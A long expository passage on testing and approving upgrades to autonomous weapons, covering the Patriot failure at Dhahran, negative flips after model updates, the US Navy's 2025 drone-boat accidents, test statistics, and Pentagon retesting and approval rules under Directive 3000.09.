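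Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. On a carrier's deck, crews train constantly, several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor can stop flight operations. People who report their own mistakes get credit instead of punishment.

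Scott Sagan compared the two accounts in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the optimists would have expected, which he took as support for Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed measure of complexity or coupling, and even a decade without accidents would not contradict it.

The Berkeley findings offer limited reassurance about upgraded weapons. The carrier crews had people on the spot who could see trouble coming, and their equipment changed slowly enough for them to learn how it behaved. A drone that gets new software every few weeks has neither advantage. Carrier groups can also fail, as the loss of the Super Hornet in 2024 showed.

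### Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), attributes this failure to the software in the battery's weapons control computer.

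Like other tracking software, the computer looked for a Scud's next echo only inside a gate, a window around the predicted position. To place the window, it needed the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection. The internal clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the software had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, much as a third never ends in decimals:

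0.1 = 0.000110011001100…

The computer, a 1970s design, had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small. The error in the clock time therefore grew steadily:

error = running time × 2⁻²⁰

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, this comes to 0.3433 seconds. The GAO's figures show how far the window moved.

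| Hours running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told the GAO that the system lost a Scud once the window had shifted by half its length, which happened after about 20 hours. If 55 metres was a 20 per cent shift, as Israeli data indicated, the window was some 275 metres long. At Dhahran it was off by two and a half times its own length. (The metres in the table assume a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second. At Mach 5, the speed the GAO gives elsewhere, the shift would be nearer 575 metres, which makes no difference to the result.)

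Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf it stayed in one place, ran for days and faced missiles more than twice as fast as those aircraft. A check soon after startup would have found a shift of a few metres at most.

The Army learned of the problem from Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. It released corrected software on 16 February, but the software did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack. On 21 February the Army told users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not say how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for so many hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock to zero. American commanders did not notice the fault themselves because they had no recordings of their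 own, having feared that attaching data recorders might shut the system down.

Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, found the official explanation incomplete. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not on the time since the computer started. If both times are too small by the same proportion, the error almost disappears when the software subtracts one from the other. Take two pulses one second apart after 100 hours:

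- With the old conversion for both, the times are 359,999.657 and 360,000.657 seconds. The difference is one second, wrong by about a millionth.
- With an exact conversion for both, the difference is exactly one second.
- With the old conversion for the earlier pulse and an exact one for the later, the difference is 360,001.000 − 359,999.657, or 1.343 seconds.

According to Skeel, the third case occurred. The Army changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict to cope with ballistic missiles. At least one change introduced a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed the routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The software therefore subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one and placed the Scud a third of a second further along its path. In this respect, the software would have tracked the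 missile better if it had kept using the old routine everywhere.

Skeel's only stated source for this is "further inquiries", and the GAO, which examined the code, does not mention the missed places. But his account explains why a constant proportional error failed to cancel, and the GAO's does not. Even a correct window might not have saved the soldiers. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

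### Better on average, worse on some images

At Dhahran, a programmer could in principle have listed every place that needed the new routine. Nobody can make such a list for a neural network, because retraining changes millions of numbers at once. Suppose an old recognition model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and its replacement gets 920.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
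| Old model right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old model wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The new model corrects 50 of the old model's errors but makes 30 that the old one did not. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls these new errors negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all images, here 3 per cent. The 30 images might be a random mixture or every ambulance photographed in snow, and the total of 920 correct images would be the same in either case.

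Flips occur even when the old and new networks differ only by chance. Training starts from random numbers, and many different networks fit the same data about equally well but make their mistakes on different images. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one network, trained on the same images from different starting points. Both were right 78.3 per cent of the time, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of the images, so replacing one with the other would produce negative flips on about 5 per cent. Replacing a much older network with a far more accurate one still produced negative flips on 3 per cent.

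Two updates that result in the same overall accuracy can also introduce different numbers of new errors. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives an example with ten samples, in which one update introduces one new error and another introduces three. Other losses do not appear in ordinary accuracy figures at all. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) covers samples on which the old model withstood deliberate tampering and the new one does not. An army that tests a new model only on untampered images would miss these losses.

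Engineers can reduce flips during training. Yan and colleagues penalised the new model for departing from the old model's outputs, more heavily on images that the old model got right. When they retrained the same network, this cut the flip rate from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3 to 30.5 per cent. Averaging the answers of many networks cut the flip rate further, to 1.7 per cent, but needed about 15 times as many parameters, too many for most small munitions.

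Adding categories makes the problem worse, and armies often want new categories. If a picture of a tank scores 6.0 for "tank" and 4.5 for "truck", the model correctly chooses "tank" by a margin of 1.5. After the army adds "armoured recovery vehicle", a tank-like machine that tows broken-down tanks, the same picture may score 6.2 for the new category, and the model gets it wrong. This change from a right answer to a wrong one is called a negative flip. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) reports a negative flip rate of 9.15 per cent after categories were added to a model trained on ImageNet, a large public set of photographs.

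The remedy adds a bonus to the new categories' scores during training and removes it afterwards, so the model learns to separate the old categories from the new ones by wider margins. To keep accuracy on the new categories from falling, the model also learns from a separate model trained on both old and new categories. Flips fell to 6.09 per cent of images, with no increase in overall error.

Recent language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive releases of several open models. On one set of programming exercises, the old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems, and their successors failed on 17 to 40 of those. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that would reveal these flips as they happened, such as low confidence or a large change between the two versions' outputs. No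 sign worked best for every task or every update, and the flips were not limited to the old model's hardest cases. Sheng and Lu showed that a system can use some of these signs to send risky cases back to the old model, though a munition doing this would need the memory and processor time for two models. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines a related case in document search, where an independently trained component replaces the existing one without any attempt to keep the two consistent.

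For a weapon, which cases an update breaks matters more than how many. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes work at Fujitsu to update a model for car images without making it worse on one specified category. The team suppressed the losses in accuracy by adjusting the training goal. An army could set the same condition for ambulances or its own vehicles, but this protects only the categories that someone thought to name and has enough pictures of. Updates also affect operators, because a crew that has learned to distrust the old model near haystacks will keep watching haystacks while the new errors occur elsewhere.

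### The Navy's drone boats in 2025

In 2025 the US Navy tested small self-steering boats, many of them under Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly. Some tests combined a boat from one company with autonomy software from another, and three went wrong within about three months.

In May, the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Anduril's Lattice software. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, and crews spent the night towing them to shore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from The Wall Street Journal. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but in a follow-up report its own personnel complained that company representatives had "misguided the military".

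On 23 June, support boats were towing drones out of Channel Islands Harbor in California with their autonomy switched off. According to an excerpt from Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026) on the blog Isegoria, one drone running L3Harris software switched into autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object, while it was still roped to a towboat. The drone sped off, crossed in front of the towboat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. It then turned back towards him. The reason remains unclear, and the 80-metre rule would not explain it. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out without serious injury.

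In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled boat, shot over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic built one boat and BlackSea Technologies the other. David Jeans of Reuters obtained videos of the collision and reported it that August. A person with direct knowledge told him that the June and July accidents both resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The table sorts the published causes.

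| Accident | Software | Integration | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: boats stop | A fault that Anduril says it fixed | Boats rejected their inputs | Sailors complained of bad guidance from the company |
| June: towboat capsizes | Autonomous mode applied its distance rule to the towboat | Towboat captain had no way to take control | Operator on the dock released the safety lock by mistake |
| July: collision | A glitch stalled one boat | Breakdown between onboard and outside software | Human error, with no details published |

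The June accident is the clearest case. The distance rule is sensible on open water, and the system had to accept the operator's command in other circumstances. The Navy's information warfare command told DefenseScoop, in *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, that the boat had received "an inadvertent command" that turned its engine on. The information warfare command halted the activity for a safety review and added procedures. According to Manson, engineers then fitted a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently, and rival companies agreed to share safety lessons. The button is a good safeguard against mistaken commands, but it would not have helped the boats in May.

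The public record does not include the reason the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one in July. The moving boat may not have detected the stalled one, or the two companies' systems may not have exchanged positions. A better sensor would help only in the first case.

The companies mostly defended their products or declined to comment. An L3Harris spokesperson said that the operator in June did not work for the company, and its head of autonomous software told Reuters that L3Harris stood behind the product's "safety, integrity and capability". The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract with L3Harris worth close to $20 million, according to two of Jeans's sources. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment to Reuters. Anduril responded to the reports of failed tests by saying that large integration events are the right place for faults to appear, because they bring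 together systems built on different assumptions (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*).

Anduril has a point. Nobody died, and harbour tests can reveal faults before an enemy does. But its argument would be more convincing if more of the lessons had been applied before the next test, since the collision came only weeks after the capsizing. Drone boats have since proved useful in war. In June 2026 one rescued the crew of a US helicopter that Iran had shot down, according to Axios' *Drone boat rescues U.S. helicopter crew shot down by Iran* (2026).

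### Autonomy software from different companies

The boats are an early example of a modular design, which lets a buyer replace the autonomy software without replacing the vehicle. The US Air Force is doing the same with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that are to fly alongside fighters with pilots. The first two types are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, separates the software that keeps the jet in the air from the mission software that plans what it does. The Air Force chose Collins Aerospace to supply mission software for the General Atomics jet and Shield AI to supply it for Anduril's. Because both jets use the standard, the Air Force can move either software package to the other jet or bring in another supplier.

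The commercial reason for modularity is that the Air Force does not have to depend on one company for decades. Modularity can also improve safety. The Air Force can replace a package that turns out to have a dangerous fault, and a fleet with two different packages is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once, as Scharre worried identical software could.

A standard interface sets the form of the messages between parts, including their units, coordinate frame, time stamp format and permitted commands. This would prevent a loss like the Mars Climate Orbiter's, and software can check messages against the standard automatically. But a correctly formed message can still cause an accident. The command that released the safety lock in June 2025, for example, was probably in the correct form.

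The standard also does not specify what a package should assume about the aircraft. At 250 metres per second, a jet pulling 6 g has a turn radius of about 1,080 metres. If a heavier weapon load limits it to 4 g, the radius grows to about 1,650 metres. Mission software trained on the lighter jet can then send a valid turn command that takes the heavier jet into a zone it was meant to avoid. A confidence score of 0.8 may also mean different things in Collins's and Shield AI's software. When jets with different packages are on a collision course, each may expect the other to give way.

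Only tests of the whole combination reveal such faults. GAO's *Software Challenges in Mission-Critical DOD Systems* listed skipping system-level integration testing among the Pentagon's recurring mistakes in the early 1990s. The Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) describes integration as even harder when it spans armed services and the parts differ in maturity. It also separates verification, which checks a system against its requirements, from validation, which checks that it performs as intended. Checking that a component conforms to an interface is verification, so it does not show that the whole system performs as intended.

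Two jets and two mission packages make four combinations. With three sets of sensors and four software versions also in use, there are 48, and an update to one set of sensors changes 16 of them. The Air Force can reduce the number by allowing only certain combinations to fly, but this gives up some of the freedom to mix components that the standard was meant to provide.

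## Testing a weapon after an upgrade

No army can flight-test a modified weapon with every combination of sensors, software, weather and enemy behaviour before using it in combat. An army that fits the thermal camera to the example munition therefore tests it in stages, starting with cheap tests that cover many situations and ending with a few expensive ones that resemble combat. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between completeness and accuracy. Methods that cover huge numbers of situations have to simplify them, while the most realistic tests are too slow and costly to cover many.

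### From recorded pictures to use in war

Testing usually begins with recordings. Engineers fly the thermal camera over roads and fields on an ordinary aircraft, label the vehicles in the images and run the new recognition model on them. If they run the old software on the same images, they can also find negative flips, the cases that only the old version got right. But the recorded flight path can't change in response to what the software detects. When a truck disappears behind a barn, a real munition might turn to look for it, while the recording continues along the original path.

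A large number of frames can make the evidence from a test look stronger than it is. Ten thousand frames may show only 40 different vehicles, and a model that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably do so in most frames of that tractor. The test is then closer to 40 trials than to 10,000. Even if the model made no mistakes in 40 independent trials, its true error rate could be as high as 7 per cent.

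Developers can also fit their software to the test. Suppose a company trains 20 versions of the model, each right 90 per cent of the time, and tests them all on the same 500 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically score about 92.5 per cent through luck alone. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, therefore requires testers to withhold one set of data from the developers. This set must share no examples with the developers' data and include unfamiliar ones.

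In a simulation, the software steers a virtual munition, and the virtual scene changes as the munition turns. Computers can run thousands of these flights overnight, much faster than real time, including flights too dangerous to try with a live warhead. The flights reveal bad decisions, such as a search pattern that never covers one corner of the area, but they cannot reveal anything the programmers left out. If every virtual rock has the same temperature as the soil, the simulation will not show that sun-warmed rocks look like engines.

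In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the munition's real processor sits on a bench, often with its cameras and fins, while a computer feeds it a simulated flight. This would expose the overloaded processor described earlier, which a simulation on a fast office computer would miss. Engineers also often shrink a trained model to fit a small processor, which can change its answers, so the test should use the shrunken version. Bench tests run in real time, so 1,000 flights of 20 minutes take two weeks of continuous running. They also don't reproduce the vibration of flight or the cooling from moving air.

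Field trials fly the whole munition against targets the test team has chosen. They are the first chance to find physical faults such as the trouble with StormBreaker's seeker covers. They are also the first stage that can hurt someone, so a safety analysis comes before them. In one method, analysts go through every command in the system and ask what happens if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. The Department of Defense describes a 2023 case in which a team applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft that a neural network was going to fly. After the mandatory safety reviews were complete, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures.

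In operational tests, ordinary crews use the munition against people who jam it, hide from it and build decoys. The Department of Defense manual *Operational and Live Fire Test and Evaluation of Software* (2024) calls for trained users and maintainers in "contested, congested, and constrained" conditions. For AI-enabled weapons, testers also have to find out whether users can predict what the system will do and react in time when it surprises them. These tests can reveal a confusing screen, or crews who trust the thermal picture too much. But they include few flights, and the people playing the enemy can only guess what a real enemy will try.

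The Department of Defense accepts that complete testing before deployment is often impossible, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It therefore recommends continuing to test and monitor weapons in use. But a munition that destroys itself is hard to monitor. It can transmit its last pictures by radio unless the link is jammed. The army will then have worse records of the flights most likely to have gone wrong than of those that went smoothly. Separate drones that film each strike would provide some of the missing records.

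### What the directive requires after a change

The Department of Defense sets the rules for retesting autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in Section 3 of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The rules apply however the weapon is procured. After a weapon's initial operational testing, the armed services must test any further change to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. They must use automated tools, such as simulation, whenever feasible, and the tests must identify any new operating states.

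An operating state is the system's status at a given moment, such as "searching, daylight camera working, satellite signal lost". The state transition matrix mentioned in the directive is a table of which states the system can move to from each other state. Each new or revised state gets its own tests, as directed by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. A change to the table "may require whole system follow-on operational T&E", meaning new tests of the complete weapon with real users.

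The thermal camera adds states in which the munition searches by heat alone or with both cameras, and it also changes the table. The new behaviour below is one plausible design.

| Event | Old munition | Munition with thermal camera |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera fails during the search | Aborts | Keeps searching by heat |
| Daylight camera fails during the dive | Aborts | Finishes the dive by heat |
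| Thermal camera fails at night | Has no thermal camera | Aborts |
| The cameras disagree about a marked target | Has only one camera | Asks the operator, aborts without a link |

The two most important changes affect what happens when the daylight camera fails. In the old munition, a broken camera always ended the attack, which was a crude but effective safety feature. The new munition continues the attack using an image that may not show a red cross painted on a roof. The abort software is unchanged and will still pass its old tests, but the munition now aborts in fewer situations.

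The directive leaves much to judgement, because it does not define "critical safety features" and the word "may" allows the test office to ask for less than a full retest. Because this design removes two reasons to abort, a full operational retest seems justified. If the thermal camera only gave the operator a second picture, tests of the new states and the new screen might be enough.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's autonomy software with new data, since a fix that takes a year is little use in a war. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. For example, an unmodified munition may need new tests if the enemy starts putting heaters in plywood decoy tanks.

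### How many tests would be enough

Suppose the munition had five sensors before the upgrade: a daylight camera, a satellite receiver, an inertial unit, an airspeed sensor and a radar altimeter. If each can be working, degraded or failed, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations. Adding the thermal camera raises this to 3⁶ = 729. The number of ways to go from one combination to another through a change in one sensor, for instance from working to degraded, rises from 2,430 to 8,748. When weather, terrain, traffic and the enemy are included, the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations.

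Even one combination takes many tests if failures are rare. If the munition fails with probability p on each flight, and the flights are independent, the chance of n flights without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough clean flights to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up

One failure along the way raises the number considerably.

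| Failure rate to rule out | Flights needed with no failure | Flights needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Flying 299 munitions in each of the 729 sensor conditions would take 217,971 flights, which an army might run in simulation but not with real munitions.

Small tests can also lead an army to reject good weapons. If the munition's true failure rate is 0.5 per cent, half the permitted 1 per cent, it has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 flights without a failure, so an army that requires a clean record would probably reject it. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, the munition would need a failure rate of about 0.035 per cent. Testers can make rejecting a good munition less likely by allowing a few failures, but the trial would then need more flights.

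The formula also assumes that test flights resemble flights in war. If all 299 take place over a dry range in summer, they provide little evidence of the failure rate over snow.

### Choosing which tests to fly

One unusual condition, or two together, is enough to trigger many software faults, so testers can learn a lot without trying all 729 combinations. Six sensors with three possible conditions each make 135 pairs of conditions, such as "thermal camera degraded, satellite receiver failed". A well-chosen set of 18 tests includes every pair twice. The Department of Defense lists combinatorial testing, which covers such interactions systematically, among the methods for its operational testers.

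The same six sensors have 540 possible combinations of three conditions, and 18 tests can cover at most 360 of them. The tests may therefore miss a fault that appears only when the daylight camera has failed, the thermal camera is degraded and the satellite signal is gone. These three conditions may well occur together, for example when smoke and jamming cover the same battlefield. Testers should add the combinations that an enemy is likely to cause, even if the mathematical method does not require them.

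A designed experiment varies several conditions together according to a plan, instead of changing one at a time. For example, the fault from the thermal camera's delayed time stamps, described earlier, appears only when the munition turns while using both cameras. Testers who try both cameras in straight flight, and then turns with one camera, will miss it. A plan that tests every combination of the two conditions needs only four kinds of flight, including the one that fails.

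Testers can also fly in batches and use the results of each batch to choose the next. The Department of Defense points out that a test with a known outcome produces little useful evidence. If the thermal model always finds a truck at 500 metres and never at 4 kilometres, the money is better spent on tests in between, where small changes in range or weather decide the result. This is an efficient way to find a weapon's limits, but it distorts the overall failure rate. Eight failures in 20 flights at the edge of the camera's range do not mean that the munition will fail 40 per cent of the time in ordinary use. Someone who sees only the totals may overestimate the failure rate, or underestimate it if the trial was full of easy targets.

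A test plan can vary only the conditions that testers thought to include. If they overlook the season and run the tests in summer, they will have only summer data, however efficient the test design is.

### When to trust a simulation

Simulation could provide the 217,971 flights, but only if the simulated munition behaves like the real one. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) requires testers to compare a simulation with live tests before approving it for a particular use under particular conditions. A simulation that predicts the munition's range well may still fail to predict what the munition's thermal camera will mistake for a tank.

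Suppose a million simulated flights produce a failure rate of 1 per cent, with a random error of about 0.02 percentage points. Testers then fly 40 real munitions and 3 fail. If the true rate were 1 per cent, fewer than one in a hundred sets of 40 flights would have three or more failures, so the simulator is probably wrong. Running it another million times would not correct the error. The Department of Defense distinguishes random error, which shrinks as the sample grows, from systematic error, which stays the same however often the simulation runs.

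The engineers find that the virtual thermal camera never gets ice on its lens. They add ice, and the simulator's failure rate rises to match the live flights. This match is weak evidence that the corrected model is accurate, because they used the same 40 flights to adjust it. The manual forbids validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it, so the team needs new flights to check the correction.

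Testers also need enough new flights to check the simulator's predictions. If the simulator predicts that the munition misses 5 per cent of targets and the real figure is 10 per cent, a trial with 20 targets will produce on average two misses instead of the predicted one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The manual requires a power analysis, in which testers calculate in advance how much live data they need to detect a difference that matters.

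The hardest conditions to assess are those with no live data, such as a mass attack through heavy jamming. Physical laws sometimes let testers extrapolate from the data they have. Heat radiation weakens with distance in a well-understood way, so results at 1 and 2 kilometres help estimate the result at 3. There is no comparable law for predicting how a neural network will label a vehicle that was not in its training data. According to the manual, a lack of live data may in some cases rule out using the simulation for those conditions.

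Simulation is most convincing for the munition's flight paths, timing and sensor failures, which engineers understand well. It is least convincing for how the munition recognizes unfamiliar objects and how an enemy reacts. An army that relies on many simulated flights can therefore have strong evidence about the weapon's simpler functions but only weak evidence about how it chooses targets.

### What old evidence is still worth

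Some earlier tests remain useful after an upgrade. Adding a camera to a munition does not change its wings, for example, and testers would rather not repeat every warhead test because of it. But it is hard to decide how far the effects of the change extend.

One way to reduce retesting is to keep critical software separate from the rest, which the Department of Defense calls code isolation in its autonomy guidebook. If a fault in the map display cannot affect the flight controls, a change to the map display needs only light testing. Changes to critical software still need full testing. The thermal camera's recognition model is not isolated in this way, because it affects the choice of target and shares a processor with the tracker. The department also warns that modular design can hide growing dependencies between components and make the cause of a failure harder to find.

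The table applies this reasoning to the munition's test record.

| Evidence from before the upgrade | Use after the upgrade |
|---|---|
| Warhead safety tests | Still valid if wiring, heat and power supply near the warhead are unchanged |
| Daylight model's accuracy on recordings | Still valid if the model and its input are unchanged |
| Tracking tests | Repeat, because the new model takes processor time |
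| Flight time and range | Repeat, because the camera adds weight and uses power |
| Tests with crews | Repeat, because the screen and the munition's behaviour differ |

Trained models are harder to test than ordinary components. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their output is hard to predict, can change sharply after a small change in the input, and depends in complex ways on the training data. Rapid changes to the system make testing harder still, because evaluators cannot easily apply one version's results to the next. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development and, where possible, adding mathematical proofs to physical tests. A proof can show that the munition's software never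 arms the warhead before launch, but proving that the software recognises a tank is much harder, because nobody can write down exactly what counts as one.

Retraining therefore creates a new version to test, even if the developers used the same pictures. The Department of Defense's manual for AI-enabled systems requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain each model, and which earlier tests the team repeats afterward (regression testing). The plans must also relate any change in performance to the earlier results. The manual lists new sensors as one reason to measure a fielded weapon's effectiveness again. As issued, it does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, because the department considers its test procedures for them immature. The manual therefore might not cover a controller that learned to fly in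 a simulator.

The Department of Defense schedules regression testing for software in general at three points: during development, during testing of the integrated system, and before delivery. Testers must also confirm that users can return to the previous version if the new one goes wrong. For the munition, returning to the old software is a safeguard only if that software still works with the new camera attached.

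Testers can give old results partial credit. Suppose the munition flew 200 times without a failure before the upgrade, and the army wants to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. If the old flights count in full, 99 more clean flights are enough. If each counts as half a flight, the army needs 199, and if they count for nothing, it needs 299. How much to discount the old flights depends on a judgement about how much the camera has changed the munition. A company with a delivery date and a commander who has to use the weapon may make that judgement very differently, which is a good reason for someone independent to make it.

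### Who does the testing

In the United States, the armed services run most operational tests themselves. Congress created DOT&E in 1983 to oversee them, and the office approves test plans for major programmes and reports independently on the results. Under Section 3 of the directive, it also decides when an upgrade that adds an operating state or changes the transition table needs further tests.

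In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using support contractors. He wrote in a memorandum that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The department's proposed 2027 budget would also reduce the office's funding.

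The argument about duplication has some merit, since the services have their own test agencies and a second review takes time. But those agencies are less independent because they belong to the services that want the weapons. The cuts also came within months of the December 2024 manuals, which require more of testers. They must use data that developers have never seen, bring in machine learning experts, check simulations against live tests, and monitor weapons for years after fielding. The services can do much of that work, but deciding whether a changed weapon needs a full retest takes people who understand the weapon and have time to examine the change, and the office now has half as many such people.

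### The Drone Dominance trials

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program takes a much faster approach. It aims to buy more than 200,000 small drones by 2027, mainly cheap ones for one-way attacks. The purchases follow a series of competitions called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the companies' drones. The first took place at Fort Benning in Georgia in early 2026 and led to orders for about 30,000 drones. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) describes the second, at Fort Carson in Colorado. Operators flew 1,858 sorties with 23 types of drone from 19 companies, in separate contests for long-range strikes and close combat. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

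In the first Gauntlet, only 24 per cent of drones reached 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 types in the long-distance trial reached 15 kilometres. The two results are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of individual drones and the second is a number of types, each of which may have needed several attempts. Even so, the companies evidently learned a lot in about half a year, which is the main argument for holding such trials often.

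The trials have two of the features that good operational testing needs, military operators and a large number of flights. The 1,858 flights average about 81 for each type. If a type flew 81 times without a serious failure, testers could be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate was no higher than 3.6 per cent. The department cannot pool all the flights to get a better figure, because a good record for one company's drone is no evidence about another's.

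Reaching 15 kilometres also shows only that a drone does not fail early. Harper reports distances, rankings and numbers of sorties, but no counts of wrong targets, lost locks or strikes on decoys. Leaving these out may be acceptable for a drone that a pilot steers to the target, but they are the important figures for one with target recognition. If 60,000 drones each had a 1 per cent chance of hitting the wrong target, the fleet would make about 600 wrong strikes. A type with that error rate would still have a 44 per cent chance of completing an 81-flight trial without a wrong strike.

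Later rounds could correct this. A further round for drones that drop bombs was due to start in October 2026, and the department plans two more Gauntlets at intervals of about six months. Adding civilian vehicles, decoys and jamming, and publishing both kinds of error, would make these rounds much more informative about autonomous functions.

### Fast fixes or fuller tests

One argument for fielding an upgrade quickly is that waiting puts soldiers at risk. Without the thermal camera, they have to fight at night with a munition that cannot detect targets in the dark, or do a more dangerous job themselves. The enemy also changes its jamming and decoys during testing, so the results of a two-year trial may be out of date by the time it ends. Combat also exposes a weapon to conditions that no test range can reproduce. A faster process might have brought the corrected Patriot software to Dhahran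 before the Scud strike there.

Dhahran also supports the case against frequent fixes. If Skeel's account is right, a hurried wartime change made the clock error fatal. Every fix is an upgrade that can break something. If each update independently has a 5 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault, ten updates have about a 40 per cent chance of introducing at least one. Frequent fixes also help only if someone notices the fault. For example, if a munition loses its link and hits a tractor, the records may show only that it disappeared.

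Combat produces data quickly, as supporters of fast fielding say. An army that launches 100 munitions a day passes 299 flights in three days. But a fault that affects 1 per cent of flights may kill people in the first week of combat, while on a test range it would destroy a few wooden targets before testers found it.

The two sides are partly talking about different failures. Crews usually notice when a munition gets lost or crashes, so an army can reasonably find such faults in use and fix them every few weeks. Wrong strikes are harder to notice and can't be undone, so an army needs much more evidence before it relies on the functions that can cause them.

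An upgrade can often be split along this line. The army could field the thermal camera early as a second picture for the operator, after tests of its power use, timing and screen. The recognition model could run in the background on the same flights without influencing the attack, while engineers compare its labels with the operator's choices. This would give the troops night vision within months and produce thousands of realistic pictures for testing the model. Separate trials would still be needed to test how the munition behaves when the model controls the attack. Commanders would also have to wait for those trials before giving the model control, which could be tempting to do early because the software would already be on board.

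## Who approves a modified weapon, and on what evidence

Once the example munition carries a recognition model, changing it from marking targets to choosing them may take only a software setting. In the United States, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve that change. These officials never review many other upgrades, including some that affect what a weapon hits.

### The senior review

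The U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, however the Pentagon bought it, and doesn't include tests, exercises or experiments.

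| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows "appropriate levels" of it | Equipment, tactics and training have demonstrated it |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon is designed to stay within the intended time and area, and its design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate item |
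| Failures | The design minimises them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data inputs and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

The officials also check any AI against the Pentagon's ethical principles. Before development there are only designs and plans, so most of the hard evidence comes with the fielding review. By then the Pentagon may have spent years and a lot of money on the weapon, which makes it harder to refuse approval.

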